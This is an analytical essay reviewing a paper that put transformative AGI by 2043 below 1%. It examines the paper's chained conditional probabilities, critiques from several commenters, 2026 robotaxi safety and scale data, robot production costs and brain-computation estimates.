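An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is "fast", in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, and an 80% chance that it is "slow", in which case each step has a 50% chance.

Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%, which happens to match the average in the paper's table. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%. But the true probability that all ten steps succeed is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or 7%, which is about sixteen times higher, even though 58% is an accurate estimate for each step.

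The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that the world is fast. The correct conditional probabilities for the ten steps are 58%, 62%, 68%, 74%, 79%, 83%, 86%, 88%, 89% and 89%, which multiply to 7%. After four successes, the chance that the world is fast has risen from 20% to 72%, so the fifth step has a 79% chance of success. A forecaster who still uses 58% for each of the remaining six steps would give them a joint probability of 4% instead of the correct 39%.

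Almost all of the 7% comes from the fast world, since the slow one contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point. This gives a quick way to test a very low forecast. In a world where every step has a 90% chance, all ten succeed 35% of the time. Someone who accepts 0.4% overall can give such a world a probability of at most about 1.1%. Someone who gives it even a 5% chance should forecast at least 1.7% overall.

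The two worlds can also represent two possibilities about the forecasters. One commenter asked whether the chance of an error in the model wasn't already higher than 1%, and Sanders replied that the 0.4% includes his uncertainty. His reply works if the errors are independent, because estimates that are too low or too high by chance don't change the expected product. It doesn't work if one mistaken belief, for instance about how much AI will help engineers, has lowered most of the estimates. If there is a 5% chance that the framework is wrong in this way, and the true probability would then be 20%, the overall probability becomes 1.4%, more than three times the original.

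The authors say they conditioned their estimates carefully, and they give examples. In a world on track for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and chips to be much cheaper. They also expect higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics in that world. Conditioning therefore raises some of their estimates and lowers others.

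One commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought the paper overestimated the risk of a depression derailing AGI. The paper starts from a 0.5% chance of a depression each year, or 10% over twenty years. Grunewald thought the risk should be well below its historical rate in a world where AI already does a large share of the work. He also noted that research papers, patents and the size of AI models show no visible dip after past financial crises. He guessed that about one crisis in ten would seriously derail AGI in such a world, while the paper's figures imply about one in two. If he is right, the probability of this step rises only from 95% to 99%, and the final result from 0.40% to 0.42%.

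Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar point about war. The paper's estimate for this step is based mainly on the risk to Taiwan, where most advanced chips are now made. But if the world has already expanded chip production massively, as the fifth step requires, it probably depends less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that today's distribution of factories may have influenced the estimate too much. Raising the probability of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% gives an overall probability of 0.5%. Ngo also argued that strict regulation would probably slow down algorithms and hardware, so it is less likely in a world where the first five steps have succeeded.

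These disputes concern the inputs rather than the chain rule, and each correction is small. But they may reflect a more general habit. Grunewald argues that people find it hard to imagine a conditional world without anchoring on the present one, and that this lowers the total more as the number of steps grows. If the same habit also affected the estimates for running costs, robots and chips, the combined effect could be large. Even if all ten published numbers were really unconditional, the joint probability would depend on how the steps overlap, but it could not exceed 16%, the probability of the least likely step. To argue for a higher figure, a critic has to dispute the 16% itself or the claim that all ten steps are necessary.

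### Steps that can make up for one another

Christiano's main complaint was that the ten steps are not really separate requirements. He compared the method to giving a 1/32 chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its mean, because each of the five has to be above its own mean. The correct answer is 50%, since a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Sanders replied that the comparison does not apply because the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. But conditioning does not help here, because if the five quantities are independent, each conditional probability is still 1/2 and their product is still 1/32. That is the probability that all five are above their means, which the sum does not require to be above its own.

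This objection does apply to the structure of the argument. If a very good algorithm can make up for poor hardware, or cheap hardware for an inefficient algorithm, then AGI does not need both to meet a fixed standard. But the objection weakens the paper less than the comparison suggests, because the hardware estimates average over a wide range of computing requirements. The 16% and 46% therefore already include the possibility of a much more efficient AGI that needs fewer chips. After reading further, Christiano added a note that part of his criticism had been unfair for this reason. He still could not see what the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for learning were supposed to measure.

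The 60% shows why the definition of a step matters. Christiano asked whether it meant a 40% chance that no algorithm of 2043 could produce AGI with any amount of computing, which he thought would be a surprising claim even about the algorithms of 2023. Sanders answered that it meant algorithms capable of learning nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. But learning time and computing cost are also separate steps later in the list. If the 60% already includes them, the product may count some of the same difficulty twice. If it leaves them out, slow progress in the past is poor evidence for it, because researchers never had unlimited computing and nobody knows what their algorithms would have done with it. Christiano thinks that algorithms and computing largely trade off, and guesses that most of what current machine learning does would have been possible with the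 methods of 2013, given far more computing and a lot of adjustment.

Careful conditional estimates could avoid counting the difficulty twice, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have to define how much computing is "realistic" and then estimate the cost step assuming an algorithm already meets that standard. Sanders later accepted Christiano's reading that the probabilities for the early steps assume nothing unusual happens in the world, and said that he and Allyn-Feuer had not taken the time to spell this out. Without exact definitions, two readers can both write down 60% and mean different things, so substituting one's own numbers into the table is less informative than it looks.

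Another problem with the 40% for fast learning is that the step in the table, inventing a way for AGI to learn faster than humans, may not be necessary. Some commenters thought it wasn't, and Sanders agrees that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023, because twenty years would be enough to train it. It would be an obstacle if AGI arrived in 2038, say, with only a few years left. So the 40% depends heavily on when the algorithms arrive, and if they arrive early the step may not be needed at all. Multiplying the steps only works here if the 40% is the chance that slow learning does not cause a delay past 2043, which is a different event from the invention in the table. One commenter wanted to drop both this step and the expansion of chip production as unnecessary, which raises the total to 2.2%. Sanders answered that neither is guaranteed, so each should have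 a probability, but that doesn't show that either is necessary.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their list of steps as generic. It does not assume a particular kind of algorithm or order of development, so a wholly new approach to AI would still count as success at the first step. The one technical commitment they acknowledge, and argue for at length, is that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories. This is a fair answer to the objection that they overlooked a rival technology, but a weaker one to Christiano, whose alternatives are different combinations of the same ingredients. He also expects AI to automate research before it can do every human job, and expects that research to bring the remaining abilities much sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect less of this acceleration, and both sides regard it as one of their main disagreements.

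Another reader divided the question into only two parts: whether there will be strong pressure to develop AGI, and whether the effort will succeed if there is. This reader could not see how to justify less than 10% for either, which gives at least 1% overall. Sanders put the probability of strong pressure at 100%, because companies were already investing billions, and replied that the essay is itself an estimate of the chance of success. With his 100% figure, a 10% chance of success gives 10% overall, twenty-five times the paper's result. The two approaches would give the same answer if people's judgments were consistent. Their answers differ, and neither approach has a track record on questions like this that could settle which to trust.

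### Surprises in one direction only

Half of the steps in the table are interruptions, which can only lower the total. Ngo first objected to their timing, arguing that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, then in the worlds where they do succeed, they will mostly do so shortly before the deadline. A war or pandemic would then have very little time to derail it, so Ngo considered a 62% chance of derailment far too high. Sanders replied that the interruptions come earlier. The first five steps give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the last five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that would otherwise have developed it by 2043.

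That reading removes the problem with timing, but Ngo saw that it creates an asymmetry. If the first part of the calculation assumes that nothing extreme happens, then extreme events can help as well as harm. He used the term "rerailments" for events that put the world on track for AGI by 2043 when it otherwise would not have been. One might be an economic boom, the opposite of a depression, that increases investment in chips and research. Even a war over Taiwan might help, and Grunewald gave a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

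Ngo's alternative has two routes to success:

P(AGI) = P(on track) × P(no derailment) + P(not on track) × P(rerailment)

He kept the paper's numbers, 1% for being on track and 38% for avoiding derailment, and supposed three possible rerailments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is then 14%, and the total probability is 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14, or 14.2%. The first term, which is the paper's own route, contributes only 0.4 percentage points.

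The 5% is the weak part of his calculation. A rerailment, as he defines it, has to deliver the algorithms, low running costs, robots and factories all at once, in worlds that were going to miss the deadline. Ngo concedes that if the paper's estimates for the first five steps are right, most of those worlds would miss it by decades, which makes rerailment much harder than derailment. But he also points out that even very small probabilities matter. With 1% for each of the three events, the total is about 3%, eight times the published figure. Sanders accepted that the paper had not given these scenarios an explicit probability, that it is very reasonable to include them, and that doing so leads to much higher numbers.

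Leaving out other routes to AGI is a gap in the structure, and it matters more for a very low forecast than for a moderate one. A neglected route with a 1% or 2% chance would add more to the total than a main route with a probability of 0.4%, but it would barely change a forecast of 30%. A few small additions could also make the "less than 1%" in the paper's title false, even if AGI remained unlikely.

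Ngo says he cares whether the figure is 3%, 30% or 60%, but not much whether it is 1% or 3%. He thinks the answer depends mainly on the first five steps. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper inference and better control of robots look to him like parts of a single trend, which would also increase chip and power production and benefit from it in turn. If he is right, these steps resemble the ten steps in the fast world, and estimating them separately will tend to understate the chance of getting them all.

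## Algorithms, learning speed and robots

Three of the ten steps concern what AI can learn and whether it can do physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 60% to the invention of suitable algorithms, 40% to a way for AGI to learn faster than humans, and 60% to cheap, capable robots. These multiply to 14%. Treating all three as certain would raise the final result from 0.4% to 2.8%, so the forecast stays low unless other steps change too. Readers can compare these three steps with existing machines more easily than the other seven, and driverless taxis now provide a real test of the reasoning behind the first two.

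### Four problems that took longer than expected

Nobody can measure how far researchers are from an algorithm that could learn nearly any human task, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders look at four narrower problems: walking, simulating a worm, driving and radiology. They consider all four far easier than AGI, yet by 2023 researchers had worked on each for about a decade or more without fully solving it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders infer that current algorithms lack something fundamental. They also consider the rapid progress of game-playing systems, image generators and language models, and estimate a 60% chance that algorithms for transformative AGI will be invented by 2043, which they call optimistic.

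An ant has about 250,000 neurons and walks over rough ground as soon as it hatches, with very little practice. Walking was much harder to achieve in robots. The best walking robots in 2023, from Boston Dynamics, could do parkour, but only because engineers had spent decades writing explicit rules for their movements. Robots that relied on neural networks did worse. Tesla's Optimus shuffled slowly across a room, and DeepMind's small football-playing robot, trained in simulation, often tripped on flat ground.

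Christiano thought this comparison was unfair to the machines. Evolution supplies most of an ant's walking program in advance, so the closest equivalent is a program that engineers supply in advance, which the parkour robots had. His objection seems right. The walking example is better evidence that machines learn movement slowly than that they can't move well.

The OpenWorm project is a weaker example. It has spent over a decade trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells have all been mapped. Its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but in 2023 the simulated worm could neither crawl nor eat. A map of which neurons connect does not give the strength of each connection, so the project may have lacked measurements more than ideas. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that researchers also have large recordings of what worms sense and what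 they do next. But the co-authors don't expect AGI to come from simulating brains, and language models can improve without anyone understanding how a worm's nervous system works.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023, three years before the longer deadline ran out, the American regulator had approved about 200 algorithms and radiologists used them regularly, but radiologists were in short supply worldwide and job advertisements for them were rising.

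Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote an explanation from Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology. Radiologists can recognise a rare condition from a single example, and Fischer thought nobody knew how to build a model that could. Radiologists also discuss their findings with other doctors, hospitals restrict access to their data, and the health system is slow to accept anything that might harm a patient. A better algorithm would help with rare conditions but would do much less about the other obstacles. Employment figures are therefore a poor measure of how well machines read scans, the subject of Hinton's forecast. They are a better guide to how long the economy takes to change after the technology works, and transformative AGI requires that change too.

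Test scores made radiology software look better than it was. If scans from the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient. This supports Naam's doubts about benchmarks, although the example comes from an older kind of AI.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Of the examples, self-driving has changed the most since 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when cars would drive themselves. They grade 27 as too optimistic and leave four open. Eight of the 31 came from Elon Musk of Tesla, so the list contains fewer than 27 independent mistakes. Three of the four open predictions were for 2023, 2024 or 2025, and those were also wrong if they meant widespread use.

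The co-authors also pointed to investors, who they thought were best placed to judge. Uber and Lyft had given up their self-driving programmes, Argo AI had closed, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was worth only $30 billion. Investors' behaviour now supports the optimists. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and in October it borrowed another $5 billion.

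Waymo said its paid rides had grown from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, across ten American cities (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By the end of October, Infobae put the number of cities at 15. These cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 claim that researchers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers is no longer true. They did say in a footnote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them.

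Waymo's driverless cars also crash less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared federal reports of driverless crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin result means very little.

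Other evidence supports this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were nearly as large relative to new cars with modern driver-assistance systems. Waymo itself claims 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles to June 2026. These results are not fully independent of the company, because only the operator can supply the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

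A sceptic can still point to the service's limits. The institute's study covers parts of four cities and leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Unusual situations still cause problems. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses.

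Waymo's cars also still need human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 occasions in the third quarter of 2026 when remote staff in California helped a car, or about one every 200 miles. The company also has not shown that it can match human costs. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter, although the division includes other businesses. Uber handles more than a million rides an hour, so Waymo's 500,000 rides a week amount to less than half an hour of Uber's business. Whether AI driving has reached "human cost and quality", which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted would happen by 2043, therefore depends on whether one looks at cost or quality.

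Most of the missed predictions about self-driving cars from the 2010s named a year between 2017 and 2022. They were four to nine years too early if the ten-city service of March 2026 counts as success. If people now expect AGI around 2030, a delay of that length would still let it arrive before 2043. The predictions made between 1940 and 1973, when no car could drive itself through traffic, missed by more than thirty years. The lesson for AGI therefore depends on whether today's language models are about as close to AGI as the prototypes of the 2010s were to a working service, or as far from it as the technology of the 1950s was.

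### Whether the missing piece is general

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* against forecasting AI from the tasks it currently fails at. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well mainly where programmers could specify the rules, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng omitted question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation. In both cases the forecasters expected improved versions of existing systems and did not foresee new abilities.

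Erdil agrees that AI still lacks good enough algorithms. By his estimate, developers already have as much computing as a brain uses, and for most tasks as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime. Since AI still can't match people in every area, he infers that its algorithms must be worse. He calculates from the physical limits on computation that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find the brain's algorithms. People have already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in the search for equally good ones. He assumes that the search could end at any total between that and 10⁴⁵, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 or more orders of magnitude, which gives the search about a 20% chance of succeeding by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

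By this calculation, 60% by 2043 does not look especially pessimistic. Starting from 10³⁰ FLOP, a 60% chance requires a billionfold increase in total computing, even without the halving. Erdil thinks the true odds are well above what his formula gives, because developers can use more computing to make up for an algorithm worse than the brain's. So the 60% depends heavily on whether computing and algorithms can substitute for each other, as Christiano also argued.

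The more damaging objection is to the choice of examples. Erdil expects AI to match people first at tasks where humans have no especially efficient algorithms, such as scientific reasoning, and later at perception and movement, which evolution has refined for much longer. If so, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are wrong that walking and driving should be far easier than AGI. These may be among the last abilities to arrive, and slow progress on them is weak evidence about office work. But the definition of transformative AGI includes physical work, so AI would not meet it until it had even the slowest of these abilities.

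Waymo's success does not fully answer their argument either. They say AGI needs a method that can learn many different jobs without billions of dollars of engineering for each one. Waymo shows that a determined company can overcome rare and difficult situations in one job, but this took almost two decades of heavy investment after a promising robot-car race in 2007. If every job required the same effort, transformative AGI would not arrive by 2043.

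Language models are much closer to a general method, but they are less reliable. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited a charity that shut down its eating-disorder chatbot within days of launch because it gave harmful advice that had not appeared in thousands of test conversations. METR's May 2026 result was 3.1 hours of software work at 80% success. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour and nobody corrected mistakes, an eight-hour day would succeed 56% of the time and a 40-hour week only 6%. This is a rough illustration, since real workers also make mistakes and fix them. Fewer than four doublings of the 3.1 hours would bring the full week up to 80%, so the problem could shrink quickly.

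### Learning by trial and feedback

The second input is how long an AI would take to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost every important skill by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and that complex jobs take 20 to 30 years of this, counting from infancy. An AI that learned like a person would need the same time, because a faster computer does not make real-world results arrive sooner. They expect hardware good enough for such an AI to appear only shortly before 2043, so the first fully trained AI chemists and lawyers would arrive around 2073.

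Their example is a chef learning to make soufflés. The chef tastes each one and changes the recipe for the next, so an AI that bakes a hundred in sequence takes as long as a human would. It could bake a hundred at once, but they would all use the same untested recipe, so it would learn less.

The co-authors see three ways to speed this up:

- **Simulation.** AI could practise in a realistic computer model of the job, as DeepMind's walking robot did. Someone would have to build accurate models of a great many jobs.
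- **Recordings.** Companies could film people at work, or have them wear sensors, and train AI on the results in the way that language models train on text.
- **Parallel experience.** Many robots could do the job at the same time and update one shared model.

They think at least one of these, or something new, would have to be extremely successful, and say their 40% estimate may be too high. They also accept that a trained AI can be copied. Once one has the equivalent of a chemistry degree, its copies could start specialising in every branch of chemistry the next day. Copying avoids much repeated training, but it can't shorten the first AI's training.

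Language models are the best evidence against the 40%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare learning without acting to raising a child strapped to a chair, with only films and other sensations to learn from, and doubt that the child could ever walk away and go to college. Their doubts come partly from games, where systems that practised against themselves became better than systems trained on human games. But a language model's first stage of training is much like the child's upbringing. The model reads text and predicts what comes next, and it learns a great deal about law, chemistry and programming without decades of practice. So recordings can replace much of the practice when a job leaves good written records. It is less clear that video could do the same for nursing or plumbing.

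Christiano replied that many copies of an AI can gain experience in parallel, so learning time is limited by the number of rounds that must happen one after another, multiplied by the length of each round. He guessed that existing methods need about 10,000 rounds, with many copies acting in each. If a round takes an hour, that is about 14 months. An AI chef practicing in a thousand kitchens at once could therefore become good at soufflés well within the deadline, even though each kitchen would contribute less than if they worked in sequence.

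By the same arithmetic, sceptics still have a case where feedback is slow. If it comes once a month, 10,000 rounds take more than 800 years. A human manager needs far fewer, since a 30-year career has only 360 months. AI would need to learn from each result about as efficiently as people do, or get most of the skill from other tasks. Sanders gives the example of a swimming instructor, who can't learn by trial and error on thousands of children because some would drown. He contrasts this with the board game Go, where a computer can simulate the game perfectly and easily work out who won. The same is true of chess, where DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

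Driving supports parts of both arguments. Waymo says its 270 million driverless miles are comparable to 300 human lifetimes of driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the software learns very inefficiently by that standard. But a fleet can collect that much experience in a few years, and what it learns carries over from place to place. Seven of the ten cities Liberal.gr lists joined the service within one year.

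The record on learning after deployment is mixed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving American self-driving vehicles fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage more than tripled. In California, Waymo's collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters on record. But Hubbard finds that the cars needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. None of these figures separates what the cars learned from what engineers changed, so they are weak evidence that AI can learn a job after starting it, as a new employee does.

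The 40% estimate now looks too low for office work. It is easier to defend for jobs where feedback is slow, mistakes hurt people and nobody has recorded the work. Of the two co-authors, Sanders said in 2023 that he was open to raising it, while Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic.

### Robot bodies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more hopeful about robot hardware. They divide the $25 an hour allowed for AI labour into $15 for computing and $10 for the robot. If a robot works for 20,000 hours before it wears out, its body can cost up to $200,000.

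To work out how many robots the world would need, they suppose that AI does a tenth of all human work, equivalent to 500 million people each working 2,000 hours a year, or a trillion hours in total. If 80% of this work needs a body, robots have to supply 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 working hours, that requires 40 million new robots a year. This figure depends on the robots' lifespan, which they estimate from other machines.

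| Working life | Comparable machine | Highest affordable price at $10 an hour | Robots needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | A long-lasting tractor | $100,000 | 80 million |
| 12,000 hours | Long-haul truck | $120,000 | 67 million |
| 20,000 hours | The co-authors' assumption | $200,000 | 40 million |
| 30,000 hours | Computer-controlled milling machine | $300,000 | 27 million |

Price did not look like the main obstacle even in 2023. Boston Dynamics sold its four-legged Spot for $75,000, and the co-authors guessed from Spot's size that the humanoid Atlas might cost about $200,000. Tesla said Optimus could sell for as little as $20,000, or $1 an hour over 20,000 hours of use. Neither the Atlas nor the Optimus figure shows what a robot capable of most manual jobs would cost, because Atlas had limited hands and Tesla had not yet begun to sell Optimus.

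These calculations also assume that every hour of a robot's life is useful. Robotaxi data suggests otherwise, since Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger. If half of a humanoid's working life were also wasted, the affordable price would fall to $100,000 and the world would need 80 million robots a year. The $10 also has to cover repairs and electricity.

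Production is a much bigger problem. Boston Dynamics had sold only hundreds of its Spot robots, and Tesla spoke of making "thousands, maybe millions" of robots. Tesla took 13 years to go from its first car to making a million cars a year. A robot maker that started in 2026 and grew at the same pace would reach a million robots a year in 2039, and would then have to grow another fortyfold by 2043. Several companies could expand at once, and AGI might speed up the building of factories, but there would still be little time. Few robots now do a complete human job for pay. Liberal.gr puts Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars, based on filings from December 2025.

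How good robot bodies must be depends on the AI that controls them. Christiano thought a sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing robots, while a weaker one would need bodies better than ours. Sanders replied that the hardware could already be tested without AI. Many people around the world would gladly control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly any companies employed them to do it, so the robots of 2023 were probably not good enough even under human control. This is a strong argument about the robots of that year, though their cost and connection delays may partly explain why so few companies hired remote operators. The test would be worth repeating with a cheap robot that has good hands.

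Whether AGI needs robots also depends on what it has to do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to replace the 60% with 100%. That is the right figure for Davidson's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, and for forecasts of remote work. They include robots because they doubt that AI confined to computers would transform the economy. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour, so at that price AI would replace only the better-paid people who work entirely on a computer. But this argument assumes that AI costs the full $25. At $2 an hour, it could take over far more work even without robots.

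Removing physical work should raise the learning input too, because many of the slowest skills to practise are physical. Setting learning to 80% and robots to 100%, with everything else unchanged, raises the result from 0.4% to about 1.3%. The 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run still lowers the result more than any other factor.

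## The brain as a measure of the computing needed

The 16% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for running costs depends on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Forecasters call such an estimate a brain anchor because they use the brain, the one known example of general intelligence, to work out how much computing AI will need.

### Counting signals between neurons

Neurons send electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. The simplest brain anchor multiplies three numbers:

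FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × operations per spike

Joseph Carlsmith made the calculation for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He used estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain lacks the energy to keep that up. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

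An arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which a computer can imitate with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case finer details matter, such as how the effect fades over time. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for whatever determines whether it fires, which comes to the same range across about 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks learning and other kinds of signalling probably would not raise the total much, though he is very unsure about learning.

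Carlsmith compares this with three other methods:

| Method | How it works | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Imitate the signalling between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Function | Take the computing needed to do the retina's job and scale it up | 10¹²–10¹⁵ with a simple model of the retina; 10¹⁶–10²⁰ with neural networks |
| Energy limit | Divide the brain's 20 watts by the least energy an irreversible operation can use | At most 1.6 × 10²² simple operations a second, and fewer FLOP/s |
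| Communication | Compare the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. He is a philosopher by training and warns that the science is far from settled. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

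Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report Carlsmith's estimate as four methods converging on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s of computation in the brain. That makes 10¹⁵ look like his minimum, when it is close to his median. It also presents the estimate as the amount of computation the brain performs, whereas he asked how much would be enough to do what the brain does. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

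### Five more orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the estimate of the brain's computation in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). They say she multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by one spike per second and one operation per spike, and often adds a factor of ten as a margin, giving 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They raise this by three orders of magnitude because real neurons are complicated, and by two more because neurons process their inputs even when they don't fire.

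The evidence for the first increase comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a network with seven layers of 128 units did very well. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, and once they removed it from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the 2021 journal version and say that about 1,000 units predicted laboratory data, but the data came from the simulation.

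They explain the second increase by comparing Carlsmith's and Cotra's method to estimating a computer file's size by counting only its 1s. A neuron that stays silent has still combined its inputs to determine whether to fire. It could fire about 100 times a second but fires only about once, so they multiply by 100. This is a fair criticism of the simple synapse calculation, but it is wrong to say that Carlsmith counts only firings, because he budgets separately for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires.

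Carlsmith had also worked out how much computing the seven-layer network would imply for the whole brain. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed that much, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure is slightly lower, so they haven't exaggerated what the experiment implies. The disagreement is over whether the network's size is a good measure of what a neuron contributes.

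### What the cost of imitating a neuron measures

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, since a smaller one might do equally well, and released their data so that others could look for one. Their network had about 10 million parameters, the numbers set by training. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) predicted the same neuron's spikes with a network of 53,000 parameters, and a second version needed only 8,000. They made the network smaller by giving it slowly fading memories, which resemble the way a neuron holds on to recent inputs.

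| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire: adds inputs until they reach a threshold | 5,000–13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley: equations for the flow of ions | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁷ |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,000 parameters | About 2 × 10⁷ | About 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Spieler and colleagues, 53,000 parameters | About 10⁸ | About 10¹⁹ |
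| Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The figures for Spieler and colleagues are rough because they are based on the assumption that computing falls in proportion to the number of parameters. On that assumption, the smallest network reduces the estimate by a factor of about 1,250, which cancels the three orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added for complexity. The last three rows are also somewhat high because they count every neuron as a large cortical one. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

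Even 10¹⁸ is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, so this line of evidence still favours a higher estimate than his. But predicting a system can take much more computing than the system itself usefully does. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. A neuron also has to grow, get energy and maintain its synapses, and some of its complexity may serve only those purposes. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, leaves it to future research to determine how much of the neuron's potential the brain uses.

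Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits as a direct test. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do the work of large networks. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith and now runs Anthropic, gave a reason to expect neurons to be simpler to simulate. Inputs arrive along branches called dendrites, and each branch can transform the sum of its own inputs before passing it on. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one transformation needs 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own transformation, raises the total only to 1,120. However, if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, branches could multiply the total by 100 or more.

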